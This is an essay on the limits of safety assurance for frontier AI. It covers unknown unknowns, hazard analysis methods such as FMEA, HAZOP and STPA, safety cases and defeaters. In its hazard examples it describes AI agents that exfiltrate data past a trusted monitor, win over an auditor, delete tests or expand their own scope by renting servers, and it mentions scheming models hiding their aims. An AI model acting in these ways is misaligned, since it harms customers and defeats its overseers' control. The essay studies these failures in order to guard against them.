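# Limits of safety assurance against unforeseen failure modes in frontier AI development

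## What a safety assurance promises, and what can remain unknown

Safety assurance means building justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. More recently, AI developers and government institutes have tried to do the same for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as the language models that write software and operate computers for their users. The usual method is to list the ways a system could do harm and show that each is under control. But the list cannot include dangers that nobody thought of, and frontier models are new and can do many things. People working in AI safety disagree about how much an assurance is worth despite that gap, and how much caution the gap justifies.

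### Basic terms

Assurance promises less than the everyday word "safe" suggests. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, which allows some risk. The International Organization for Standardization's road-vehicle standard 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Under the same standard, a risk is "unreasonable" when people judge it unacceptable in its context by society's moral concepts. Measurement alone therefore cannot settle whether a system is safe enough, because that is partly a moral question.

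A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a failure mode is a particular way a system can go wrong. For example, an AI agent's ability to change a hospital's records is a hazard, and overwriting the wrong patient's file after misreading a name is a failure mode. Residual risk is the risk that remains after developers add safeguards such as backups, permission prompts and monitoring. It includes the risk from failure modes nobody has identified, so an estimate based only on identified ones may be too low.

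*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition under which frontier models "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models that qualify therefore change over time, and evidence about last year's frontier model is evidence about a different system. Developers set out their commitments in safety frameworks, which are published policies on the severe risks a company tracks and what it does when a model comes close to posing them. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many of these frameworks concentrate on a model's dangerous capabilities and propensities. Some also provide for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting.

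### Four claims from one clean test

Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision. The company has given the agent 5,000 tasks on an isolated computer, and its reviewers have found no destructive action. People might make at least four different claims based on that result.

The weakest assurance is that nobody saw a failure. It describes what reviewers observed in the past, so it would be true even if they had checked only for deleted files while the agent was copying passwords into a log.

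The company can say that the agent passed the test only if it set a standard beforehand, such as no more than one destructive command in 5,000 tasks. Without a standard, finding no failures means little, because nobody has said what would count as a failure. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, goes further and argues that exploring or verifying the safety of a machine learning model is meaningless without a safety standard. That is too strong, because exploration without a standard can still uncover real faults.

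The claim that an agent will not fail in use is a forecast, which engineers usually weaken to a maximum failure rate, such as one failure in a million uses. Supporting this forecast requires tests that resemble real use and testers who can recognise every kind of failure that matters. ISO uses separate terms for the forecast and the test. An acceptance criterion expresses the tolerable level of risk, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre. A validation target is a result that helps to argue that the criterion is met, such as a set number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour, but a car can meet this target and still exceed the accident rate.

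AI testing often blurs this distinction. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks. They found that 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, and they criticise benchmarks that present such proportions as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. In one example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Although these scores are similar, hateful requests are more common in a collection of real conversations. Once the researchers adjust for that, the estimated exposure is about 1 in 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 in 100,000 for hate and toxicity. The adjusted figures still cover only harms that somebody had already named.

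The strongest claim is that the agent cannot fail under any circumstances, including those nobody has imagined. No number of successful runs can establish this. A proof or a physical barrier may rule out one narrow failure. For example, an agent on a machine with no outside connection cannot email a customer list to a stranger. This holds only if the machine really has no connection, and the barrier does not prevent other things the agent might do to the list.

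Feakins and colleagues believe that much current work on frontier AI moves too easily from the weakest of these claims to a decision to release. In the literature they criticise, a system counts as safe to deploy because its developer cannot find issues with it. They compare this with aircraft engines, whose safety rests on engineering decisions made throughout development, and for which tests such as firing birds at the blades are only one step among many. The comparison is a fair criticism of relying on final tests, but AI developers have fewer design decisions of that kind to offer as evidence. An engine's designers choose its parts and can explain what each is for, whereas a language model acquires most of its behaviour in training.

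### Known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns

The best-known terms for what a test may have missed come from a Pentagon briefing on February 12, 2002. A reporter asked Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, whether there was evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, since some reports had found no direct link. According to the transcript of CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld replied that there are known knowns, which we know we know; known unknowns, which we know we do not know; and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", which he thought tended to be the difficult ones.

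A reporter objected that the question had been about whether Rumsfeld knew of any evidence, not about something unknowable. The objection is good and applies well beyond Iraq. Almost any subject has unknown unknowns, so pointing out that they exist does not support a particular suspicion, though it can weaken a confident denial.

The wording is older than the briefing and comes from engineering. In 1968 the American general William Bunker divided the technical problems of complex weapons into known unknowns and unknown unknowns. Hudson Drake, of the aerospace company North American Rockwell, wrote that year of "unanticipated unknowns", and by 1969 the industry was calling them "unk-unks". Rumsfeld recalled in his memoir *Known and Unknown* that a variant of the phrase came up in conversation with William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission on missile threats in the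 late 1990s. Members of the commission worried that when some intelligence briefers lacked information about an activity, they inferred that it had not happened and would not happen. A developer makes the same inference when they conclude that no failure will occur because they have seen none.

In safety work, a known known is a failure mode that people have identified and understand well enough to estimate. Suppose the coding agent sometimes invents a software package name, which an attacker could then register and use to distribute malicious code. The developer has found that the agent does this about three times in 1,000 tasks and has added a filter.

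A known unknown is a question or failure mode that people have identified but whose answer, likelihood or size they do not know. For example, the longest test of the agent lasted eight hours, but customers plan to leave it running for weeks. The developer is aware that it does not know how the agent will behave over that time, and it can test longer runs, forbid them or accept the risk.

An unknown unknown is a failure mode that the assessors have not thought of. They cannot give a current example of their own, because naming one makes it known, but someone describing a hypothetical case can. Suppose an AI coding agent leaves notes in shared code to help whoever works on it next. Other companies' agents follow the notes as instructions, so one bad shortcut spreads through dozens of firms. The developer tested the agent's code but never considered that errors could spread through the notes,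 so the test results were clean but did not cover them.

### Unknown to whom, and when

In this sense, a hazard is unknown to a particular person or group at a given time. For example, a university researcher may have published a paper on instructions spreading through code comments a year before the release, but the hazard is still missing from the developer's list. An engineer inside the company can also know about the hazard but never speak to the people writing the assessment. ISO similarly notes that an insufficiency in a vehicle's specification can be known or unknown at a given point in the system's life.

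Yu and colleagues give some idea of how common such gaps may be in AI testing. They sorted their 210 benchmarks by whether people are aware of a risk and whether they understand it. 170 benchmarks tested for known knowns, such as recognised kinds of bias, and 33 tested for new forms of understood risks. Only five tested for what the researchers call unknown knowns, problems that one research community has documented but safety tests rarely include. Their main example is distribution shift, a model's loss of performance on data unlike its training data, which machine learning researchers have studied for years.

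The remaining two benchmarks fell under unknown unknowns. They used open-ended methods, such as having language models write the test questions or letting several agents interact. These methods can produce behaviour that the testers did not predict, but a test cannot aim at a failure that nobody has conceived. The counts cover published benchmarks, which are only part of the testing a developer does before release.

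If someone outside the company knows of a hazard that its staff have missed, reading more widely or consulting other people may be enough to find it. This is one reason to ask for outside red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail so that faults are found before they do harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a rating of developers' policies, gives separate marks for open-ended searches by a company's own staff and by third parties. If nobody has thought of the failure, outsiders can still find it by experiment, but they have no existing knowledge of it to share.

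People also confuse unforeseen failures with unforeseeable ones. A failure is unforeseen if the assessors did not think of it, and unforeseeable only if they could not have thought of it with the information, methods and time they had. The second claim is much stronger, and people have an interest in making it after an accident.

In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, a study for the US road-safety agency, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) analysed a generic motorway-driving system on paper, without simulation or road tests. They found 59 potential triggering events connected with the limits of sensors, algorithms and the system as a whole, and another 22 connected with foreseeable misuse. Some of these events came from going through the categories that officials use to record fatal crashes. For example, a car that can no longer detect the lane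 markings may follow the vehicle in front, which may be swerving. A design team could easily fail to foresee this case, even though records of erratic drivers had existed for decades.

Many accidents look more predictable in hindsight than they were, so being able to explain a failure afterwards does not show that it was foreseeable. A fairer test is whether a method available at the time, applied to information available then, would have revealed the failure with reasonable effort.

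### What Knight and Stirling add

Rumsfeld's three terms separate what people have thought of from what they have not, but they are less precise about how well anyone can measure the dangers people have thought of. The economist Frank Knight had addressed that question in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), which reserved "risk" for what people can measure and "uncertainty" for what they cannot. In Knight's sense, the chance of rolling a six is a risk, while the chance that a coding agent will damage a company's systems in its third week of continuous work is an uncertainty if no one has run it for more than a day.

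Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty marks the step from a known unknown to a known known. To take that step, the developer needs a defensible basis for a probability, since an expert can always write "0.1%" in a table without one. The boundary is less sharp than the two terms suggest, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on rare events, denies that pure, fully measurable risk exists outside artificial settings. Knight also did not say whether people facing uncertainty know what the possible events are, so his distinction does little to separate a listed danger with no defensible probability estimate from a danger missing from the list.

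Andy Stirling, who studies the use of science in policy, separates those two cases by asking how well the likelihoods are known and how well the possible outcomes are known. Together, the answers give four categories.

| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Good basis for likelihoods | Risk | Ambiguity |
| Poor basis for likelihoods | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

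Unknown unknowns roughly correspond to ignorance, but Rumsfeld's triple has no counterpart to ambiguity. Suppose the coding agent deletes 400 old tests from a project because it judges them obsolete. Everyone agrees on what happened and how often it happens, but the customer calls it damage while the developer calls it tidying up. A test record can be clean simply because the graders used the developer's definition of harm, and more runs would not resolve the disagreement.

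Stirling's larger complaint is that experts giving advice come under pressure to offer a single definitive interpretation, and that even those who acknowledge uncertainty tend to reduce it to measurable risk. In an AI assessment, that habit would produce a low score where the assessors had no good basis for a figure.

### The road-vehicle scheme

ISO 21448 adds a procedure for the "safety of the intended functionality", which means safety from hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken. For example, a camera may work exactly as specified and still miss a pedestrian in low sun. The standard is therefore closer to AI assurance than older methods that look for faulty parts, and it explicitly includes functions that use machine learning.

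The scheme sorts driving scenarios by whether the designers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Area 1 holds the known scenarios that the car handles safely, area 2 the known hazardous ones, area 3 the unknown hazardous ones, and area 4 the unknown harmless ones. Becker and colleagues, working from the 2019 version, describe how scenarios move between areas. For example, when a road test or an analysis reveals a dangerous combination of glare and road layout, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2. It moves to area 1 once engineers have changed the design or restricted its use, and shown that the change works. The specialists they interviewed thought it unlikely that anyone would ever empty area 3, and any scenarios left there add to the residual risk.

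So the standard requires an argument that the risk left in area 3 is low enough, but it doesn't require every scenario there to be found. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*, explain that designers evaluate known scenarios explicitly but must rely on statistical testing for unknown ones. They also warn that the size of each area represents the number of scenarios, not the amount of risk. A hundred unknown scenarios that each cause a scratch may matter less than one that kills. Manufacturers must also set up field monitoring before release, in case previously unidentified hazards emerge.

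Researchers have questioned how firmly the standard can support a decision to release a car. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that the standard suggests 16 ways to evaluate residual risk but no method for determining the size of the hazardous set. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) objects that the standard assumes developers can write sufficiently complete specifications before deployment.

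The scheme is even harder to apply to frontier AI. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse, which developers of general-purpose models have to consider. Cars can also cause harm in only a fairly small number of ways. Becker and colleagues needed just four vehicle-level hazards for their motorway system, including leaving the lane and moving into an occupied one, and most of their work went into finding the circumstances that could cause them. A general-purpose model has no comparably short list of hazards, so its testers have to look for kinds of harm that their marking scheme does not yet include, as well as for unfamiliar circumstances.

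## How hazard lists and safety cases are built

Engineers base most of their later work on the hazard list, so omissions from it matter a great deal. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes eight steps engineers follow to assure critical systems such as aircraft flight controls. Engineers first describe the system's environment and what the system must do there. They then look for circumstances that could cause harm, such as the aircraft's nose pitching down without a command. They write safety requirements and check that these address every hazard they have found. They then specify how the system will work, build it, verify that it meets the requirements, and assemble an overall case for approval.

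If a hazard is missing from the list, nobody writes a requirement for it or designs and tests a safeguard against it, and the people who approve the system never read about it. The hazard will still get through even if all the later work is excellent. The list can be corrected, but only if somebody notices the danger. Engineers who find a new hazard while designing or building the system can send it back to the earlier steps. They also have to consider hazards that their own safeguards introduce, such as the failure of a fire suppression system.

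Aviation experience suggests that assurance usually goes wrong when engineers identify hazards and set requirements to cover them. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because of a failure in verification, even though the methods are mostly code review, automated code analysis and testing. They trace all modern aircraft failures to the step where engineers check that the safety requirements cover the hazards, and sometimes further back, to the hazard analysis or the description of the environment.

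AI developers struggle with verification because they do not know in detail how a trained model works, and with hazard analysis because they sell general-purpose models for uses they cannot predict. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications on top of a model must do the early steps themselves. They also criticize Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to prove that an AI system meets a formal safety specification. The proposal covers only three of their eight steps and omits hazard analysis, which they consider among the hardest and most prone to failure.

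### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which the US military introduced in the late 1940s, starts with a list of every component in a system and the ways each one could fail. For each failure, analysts record the likely cause, the effect on the rest of the system, and any existing controls. Many teams then score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to decide which failures to deal with first.

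For the coding agent from the earlier examples, the components might include the language model, a filter that blocks dangerous commands, a permission prompt and a backup service. One row of the analysis could cover the filter failing to recognise a delete command written in an unusual way, so that the customer loses files, although a nightly backup limits the damage. Scores of 8 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 5 for detection multiply to 120. This number helps rank the rows but does not measure risk, because a severity of 8 is not twice as bad as 4 in any defined sense.

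The developer overlooked the hazard in which other companies' agents treat its agent's notes in shared code as instructions and spread a bad shortcut. This hazard has no row in the FMEA table because no component fails. The agent writes a helpful note, the code repository stores it, and the other agents read it, all as intended. Analysts using FMEA also tend to miss combinations of failures, because they normally consider failures one at a time.

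A language model is hard to analyze this way. An engineer can list the ways a valve fails, such as sticking open, sticking shut or leaking. For a language model, an entry like "produces harmful output" is too broad to help anyone design a safeguard. More specific entries are useful, but it is not obvious when the analyst has written enough of them.

### Hazard and operability studies

Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team divides a plant's design into sections and states what should happen in each, such as cooling water flowing to a reactor at a certain rate. A leader then goes through a set of guide words, including "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as" and "other than". Combining "no" with "flow", the team discusses why the water might stop, what would happen to the reactor, and whether existing safeguards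 are enough, then records the answers.

The method can find hazards that do not start with a broken part. For the coding agent, a team could examine the flow of changes from the agent to the customer's project. "No" suggests an agent that reports that the job is finished but has saved nothing, while "more" suggests one that changes 400 files when the customer wanted only four changed. "As well as" might lead someone to point out that the agent writes notes as well as code, which comes close to the overlooked hazard.

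The team would still have to ask who reads the notes. If nobody in the room knows that other companies' agents may obey the notes, the team will probably record the deviation as harmless. The team can also miss a hazard earlier, because it applies guide words only to the flows on its diagram. If the diagram stops at the customer's project, nobody will discuss what passes from there to other companies.

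### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control, in which people or machines do not keep a process within safe limits. Such failures can happen even if every component works. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to an AI agent that helps staff at an AI company run research experiments. The agent can edit code and use the web, but nobody knows whether it is trustworthy, so the company uses safeguards, including a human auditor and a weaker, trusted model that monitors the agent. Other researchers had already sketched a safety case for this arrangement.

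The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes the people involved would find unacceptable, and hazards, which in STPA are system states that will cause a loss under the worst conditions. Mylius listed six losses and took 18 hazards from an existing threat model, then concentrated on the hazard of the agent sending sensitive data to outsiders. Analysts negate each hazard to get a constraint, in this case that the agent must not send such data.

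The next stage is to map who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. The map for the AI company included an order from the security team to shut the agent down. For each such control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller

- fails to take the action,
- takes it when it is unsafe or takes it incorrectly,
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
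- continues it for too long or stops too soon.

In the final stage, the analyst works out how each unsafe action could happen. In one of Mylius's scenarios, a security team might delay the shutdown after the agent has tried to steal data, because managers want to finish important research and the security staff lack the authority to overrule them. Other scenarios included a software bug that left the agent's memory intact after a reset, and an auditor whom the agent had persuaded to trust its work. An analyst using FMEA could easily have found the memory bug, but the delayed shutdown would be harder to find because it arises from conflicting goals rather than a defective part.

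Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss. The study is a useful demonstration but does not measure how much better STPA is. The earlier safety case was a sketch and was not meant to be exhaustive, so its lack of these scenarios is weak evidence that its writers would have missed them in a full analysis. No second team examined the same system with another method, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might produce similar results.

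Unlisted hazards can drop out of STPA too. Analysts count a control action as unsafe only if it could lead to a hazard on their list, and in this study the list came from people who had already decided what to worry about. All six losses were to the AI company, although Mylius notes that a full analysis might include others, such as damage to national security. With a similar list, the coding agent's developer could map its controls perfectly and still ignore bad shortcuts spreading through other firms. However, analysts who follow a scenario to its consequences may discover a new type of risk and add it to the list.

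Even an imperfect method may improve on current practice. Mylius found that developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but described no systematic way of identifying hazards. Mylius argues that without one, a company cannot be highly certain that it has found every significant risk. That seems right, because an outsider reading the minutes of a brainstorming session cannot tell which parts of the system nobody discussed, while a systematic record makes at least some of those gaps visible.

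### How many hazards do these methods miss?

Nobody has a complete list of a system's hazards, so it is hard to measure what share of them a method misses. Researchers can compare an old analysis with the accidents that followed, but this catches only the hazards that have caused an accident so far. They can also have two teams analyze the same system, which shows what one team found and the other missed, but not what both missed.

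In a pilot study at Google, according to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months applied STPA to the reliability of a service and found defects. Doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major past incidents. The result suggests that Google's usual methods had left important gaps and that a modest effort could find some of them. It doesn't show what share of defects STPA finds, because nobody knows how many the engineers missed. The engineers also knew what kind of service it was and how it had behaved, which the original designers did not.

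Two teams can try to estimate how many hazards they have both missed by comparing their lists, a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the hazards that exist, the total is 30 divided by 0.6, or 50. Together the teams have found 46, which leaves about four undiscovered.

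This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find, and neither is likely. Two teams of AI engineers have usually read the same papers and worry about the same things, so their lists overlap heavily and the estimate of what is missing comes out too low. A hazard that neither team could have imagined won't appear on either list, so it doesn't affect the calculation. The method may therefore roughly indicate how many ordinary hazards a team has overlooked, but not how many unknown unknowns remain.

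### A small safety case

Developers can use their hazard analysis to build a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts that British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. The regulators set goals and left the operators, who knew the equipment best, to show how they would meet them. Other British industries, including offshore oil and railways, adopted the same approach after major accidents.

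*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for applying the idea to general-purpose models, divides a safety case into four components. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. Under this proposal, the reader should treat the system as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly otherwise. In the paper's example, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

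*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four categories of argument that developers can make for a system's safety. One is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues suggest this argument for the models of 2024. For systems with much more dangerous capabilities, they expect developers to argue that safeguards work or that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophic harm.

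A case for the coding agent could be much smaller. Suppose its scope is one version of the agent, running for up to eight hours at a time on customers' computers with nightly backups. The objective is fewer than one serious loss per million tasks. The developer's main claim is that the agent meets this objective within this scope. The developer argues that its analysts have found five significant hazards, each is under control, and there are no others. Each claim in the table means that the event will be rare enough to meet the objective.

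| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will not destroy files that customers cannot restore | Drills in which staff restored deleted files | The agent can delete the backups as well |
| It will not expose passwords | A scan of everything the agent wrote in tests | The scan does not recognise some customers' passwords |
| It will not install malicious software packages | Tests of a filter that allows only approved packages | An attacker takes over an approved package |
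| It will not write code with serious security flaws | Specialists' review of a sample of its code | The sample leaves out a language many customers use |
| It will not obey instructions that attackers hide in files | A red-teaming report | The red team tried only English instructions |
| There are no other significant hazards | A hazard analysis and an outside review | Other companies' agents obey the notes it leaves in shared code |

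The argument depends on the last claim, because even if the developer proved the other five beyond doubt, the agent could still be dangerous in a sixth way. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the last claim as a side-claim, a statement that has to be true for the smaller claims to establish the main one. The cases that Mylius suggests building from STPA also depend on such a claim. In these cases, a developer divides safety into losses, losses into hazards, and hazards into unsafe actions and their causes. This structure makes it easier to spot a missing cause of a listed loss, but no part of the case covers a loss that nobody listed.

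The last claim also rests on a different kind of evidence. Restoration drills test the backups directly, whereas a hazard analysis report describes how people searched for hazards and what they found. Buhl and colleagues include such a report in their example, covering the method, the categories of risk and outside checks. The report can show that the search was competent and thorough, but no document can prove that it found every hazard, and one new hazard could refute the claim at any time.

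The word "significant" makes the claim more realistic because the developer only needs to list hazards that could raise the risk above the objective, not every way the agent could annoy a customer. But the developer cannot assume that the missing hazards are minor, because judging whether a hazard is significant requires some idea of what it is.

### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a doubt or objection that, if correct, would undermine a claim in a safety case. It can contradict the claim, as when a customer reports that the agent deleted a folder and its backup. It can also concern the evidence, as when staff who ran the restoration drills recorded failed attempts as successes. Or the evidence may be sound but fail to support the claim, for example because the drills used small projects and customers have large ones.

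In eliminative argumentation, engineers build a safety case by supposing that the agent is unsafe, listing the reasons why it might be, and trying to rule out each one. If they list nine reasons and rule out seven, everyone can see which two remain. The approach directs attention to possible failures, but ruling out all nine increases confidence only to the extent that the list was close to complete.

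Bloomfield and Rushby developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. The smaller claims at each step of an argument should logically imply the larger one, and any step where they don't needs special scrutiny. Reviewers challenge claims with objections called defeaters, and the developer must refute each one or accept it openly as a residual risk. Refuted defeaters can stay in the file so that later reviewers know someone has already considered them. The method also allows counter-cases, in which people argue for the opposite conclusion.

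The goal is an "indefeasible" case, one for which reviewers cannot conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. This standard is demanding for doubts that reviewers can think of, but weaker for unknown unknowns, because reviewers can still agree that a case is indefeasible if it misses a failure mode that none of them can conceive of. The method is useful because reviewers search for problems before they agree, and different reviewers may find different problems.

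Assurance 2.0 also includes a way to judge how much a search has achieved. Reviewers compare how likely they would be to see the evidence if a claim were true with how likely they would be to see it if the claim were false. One measure is the logarithm of the ratio between the two,

log [ P(evidence given the claim) / P(evidence given that the claim is false) ].

Suppose the developer is 80% confident that its hazard list is complete, and a new team looks for gaps and finds none. The team was certain to find nothing if the list is complete, but if it shares the developer's blind spots, it might also find nothing 80% of the time when the list is incomplete. In that case, confidence rises only from 80% to about 83%. If the team could find a gap in an incomplete list nine times out of ten, the same result would raise confidence to about 98%.

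A developer cannot easily tell which kind of team it has hired. It could test the team by secretly removing some known hazards from the list and counting how many the team puts back. This would expose a careless team, but a team that puts back every known hazard may be much worse at finding hazards that nobody has thought of yet.

### Adding up confidence

A safety case contains several claims, and the confidence in all of them together is usually lower than the confidence in any one. Suppose the developer is 95% confident in each of the first five claims about the coding agent. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is

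0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77,

or about 77%. If the developer is 80% confident that the hazard list has no significant gap, the figure for the whole argument is 0.77 × 0.80, or about 62%. To reach 95% overall, the developer would need a little over 99% confidence in each of the six claims.

Claims are independent if learning whether one is true would not change the confidence in the others. Claims in a safety case often aren't. All five here may rest on the assumption that the test tasks resemble customers' work, so they will tend to be true or false together. The chance that all five hold could then be well above 77%, but if the assumption is wrong, several safeguards may fail at once.

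Adding up the doubts gives a minimum confidence without assuming that the claims are independent. Five doubts of 5% make 25%, so the developer can be at least 75% confident in the five claims together. Adding the 20% doubt about the hazard list lowers the minimum to 55%. Bloomfield and Rushby mention this kind of worst-case calculation as one conservative way to combine confidence. The maximum is 80%, even with perfect evidence for the other five claims, because the whole argument cannot be more likely to hold than its weakest necessary claim.

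There are two good objections to such calculations. First, the result depends on how finely the developer divides the argument. A developer who splits the claim about passwords into ten smaller claims and assigns 95% to each will get 60% for that part alone, without having learned anything new about the agent. Second, 62% is the probability that every step of the argument is true, not the probability that the agent is safe. The agent may be safe even if one step is false, for instance because the backups protect customers from a hazard that nobody listed.

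The most serious objection is that nobody knows where the 80% came from. The developer can base its confidence in the restoration drills on a count of successes and failures, but it has no comparable record for the completeness of its hazard lists. In Knight's terms, the 80% presents an uncertainty as a risk. Bloomfield and Rushby call the available ways of assessing the probability that a case is right "fairly weak", and see them as useful mainly for deciding how much effort a given risk deserves. The arithmetic is useful for that purpose here, because it shows that if a developer's hazard list is doubtful, more testing of known hazards will soon stop helping.

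### The dispute over AI safety cases

Buhl and colleagues argued that developers should start writing safety cases even though the methods were immature. Making the argument explicit helps both the developer and outside reviewers find weaknesses in it. For example, a company following its safety framework would have to show that it had stayed below its capability thresholds and also explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable. The format is also flexible enough to remain usable as technology changes. Buhl and colleagues admitted that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of future systems with more dangerous capabilities.

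There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents in any field. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, but practitioners can seldom tell whether a safety case prevented an accident. Habli and colleagues support using safety cases but acknowledge that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible, not because of conclusive evidence. They also warn that safety cases can become a paperwork exercise, a problem that investigators identified after the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in 2006.

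Feakins and colleagues object to relying on final tests as part of a wider complaint that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the practice. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. Such a case for an AI model would also cover the choice of training methods and whether to build a design whose reasoning people cannot follow. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers who leave these things out can no longer cite the use of safety cases in other industries as a reason to trust their own.

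This criticism matters for unforeseen failures because developers have more opportunities to notice surprises, and more ways to respond to them, while they are still training a model. The criticism is partly about emphasis, since Feakins and colleagues recognise that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of the life cycle and that Clymer and colleagues think their framework could apply to training. Practice has begun to change. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears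 at each level of capability.

Another long-standing objection is that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Nancy Leveson, the American engineer who developed the ideas behind STPA, raised this problem of confirmation bias in 2011 and argued that engineers should look for ways the system could be unsafe. Supporters of safety cases have largely accepted the point. Bloomfield and Rushby name complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards in assurance and use defeaters to counter them.

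OpenAI's guidelines contain a similar measure, according to 卜 in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the case and independently estimates the risk. The training team has to respond, and any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. The company must also have a plan to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case. These are sensible protections against bias, but the dissenting writer still works for the company and probably knows much the same research as the training team. The report is therefore more likely to expose a weak argument than a hazard that nobody there knew about.

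Another critic, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, thinks companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance. As Mylius summarises the argument, they would have to make their systems secure enough and deal with the risk of scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers. Greenblatt also believes that the safety case format harms people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. Mylius adds that a hazard analysis can improve a company's understanding of its risks even if the company releases a model without high assurance. Both replies are reasonable, but neither explains how a developer would show that a model is not scheming.

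By late 2026 the dispute had moved on to whether safety cases should decide how fast AI companies proceed. Under one popular proposal, a company would have to stop development if outside auditors found its argument for deploying a model unconvincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under pressure to let the company continue, and their approval could make a dangerous project look responsible. A case about deployment would also leave out dangers that exist without it, such as the theft of a company's research. A broader safety case could address this last objection by covering theft. The worry about auditors is harder to answer, because requiring a convincing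 argument does little good if no one can tell whether it is convincing.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but that people now work under more time pressure and AI can produce a coherent document that nobody involved understands. Mylius sees it as a benefit of systematic hazard analysis that companies can hand more of the work to language models, but this problem complicates that benefit. A model may fill in an STPA table quickly and correctly, but the engineers who would have done the work lose a chance to notice that something is missing.

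Barrett and colleagues propose that the person deciding on a release make a separate case for their own understanding. They would have to show that they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise four things: the system in its setting, the argument for its safety, the decision, and how they have framed it. They would also state what they do not understand and whether it matters, and treat a feeling of unease as a reason to look for new defeaters. The researchers tried the approach on a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They devised tests of understanding but have not yet given them to any decision-makers. Even if the tests work, they will measure only how well a person understands the known risks, along with the gaps that person is aware of.

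Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, raises the more basic question of whether safety engineers' concepts fit advanced AI. Engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for. A boundary that is too narrow leaves out risks they should address, and one that is too wide makes them responsible for things they cannot control. They then assure the system only under stated conditions, known as its operational design domain, such as driving on motorways in daylight. Long argues that anyone applying these methods to highly capable AI will face the same unsolved scientific problems that researchers study in agent foundations, the theory of what agents are and how they reason.

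Suppose the coding agent can rent a server, install a copy of its tools there and pay a contractor to run a program. The developer could not say before release whether the server and the contractor belong inside the system boundary, because the agent itself added them to the system. The agent can also change the conditions of use by creating an environment that nobody assessed.

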